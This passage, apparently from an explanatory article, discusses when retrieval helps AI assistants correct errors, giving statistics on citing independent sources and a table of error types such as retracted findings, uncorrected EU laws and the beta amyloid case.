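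The researchers then trained a model to use evidence better, without letting it search for more documents. Before training, 284 of 512 test answers cited at least two supporting sources, and 43% of those lacked independent support. After training, 488 answers cited at least two, and 35% of those lacked independent support. Most of the improvement therefore came from more answers citing several sources. When every retrieved page depends on one source, a model can report this, but it needs another search to find independent evidence.

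### When does a lookup help?

Retrieval is most likely to help when a correction exists, the search ranks it high enough to reach the model, and a label makes clear what it corrects. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time. Gracia's test with corrected laws showed that the label matters a great deal. Results are less predictable without a clear correction. Koopman and Zuccon found that a retrieved passage helped some models with psychological myths but not others.

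Different errors require different searches:

| Error | What could correct it | Why a search may still repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction is rare among patients on opioids | The 1980 letter itself, or the 2017 analysis | Many papers state the claim directly, and the letter's title seems to confirm it |
| An uncorrected passage in an EU law | The corrigendum or consolidated version | The original publication remains online unchanged |
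| A retracted finding | The retraction notice | Later papers repeat the finding without mentioning the notice |
| Beta amyloid as an established cause of muscle disease | The six critical experiments | Supportive papers rarely cite them |
| A wrong date in an obscure field | An original record, if one survives | There may be no document that says the date is wrong |

In the beta amyloid case, an assistant that followed references from the supportive papers would rarely reach the experiments that cast doubt on the claim, so it would have to search separately for tests of it.

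Even a careful assistant may find only copies of the wrong date. It could still report that they all seem to depend on one source it couldn't check. An assistant that counts matching passages would state the date confidently and link to several papers that repeat it.
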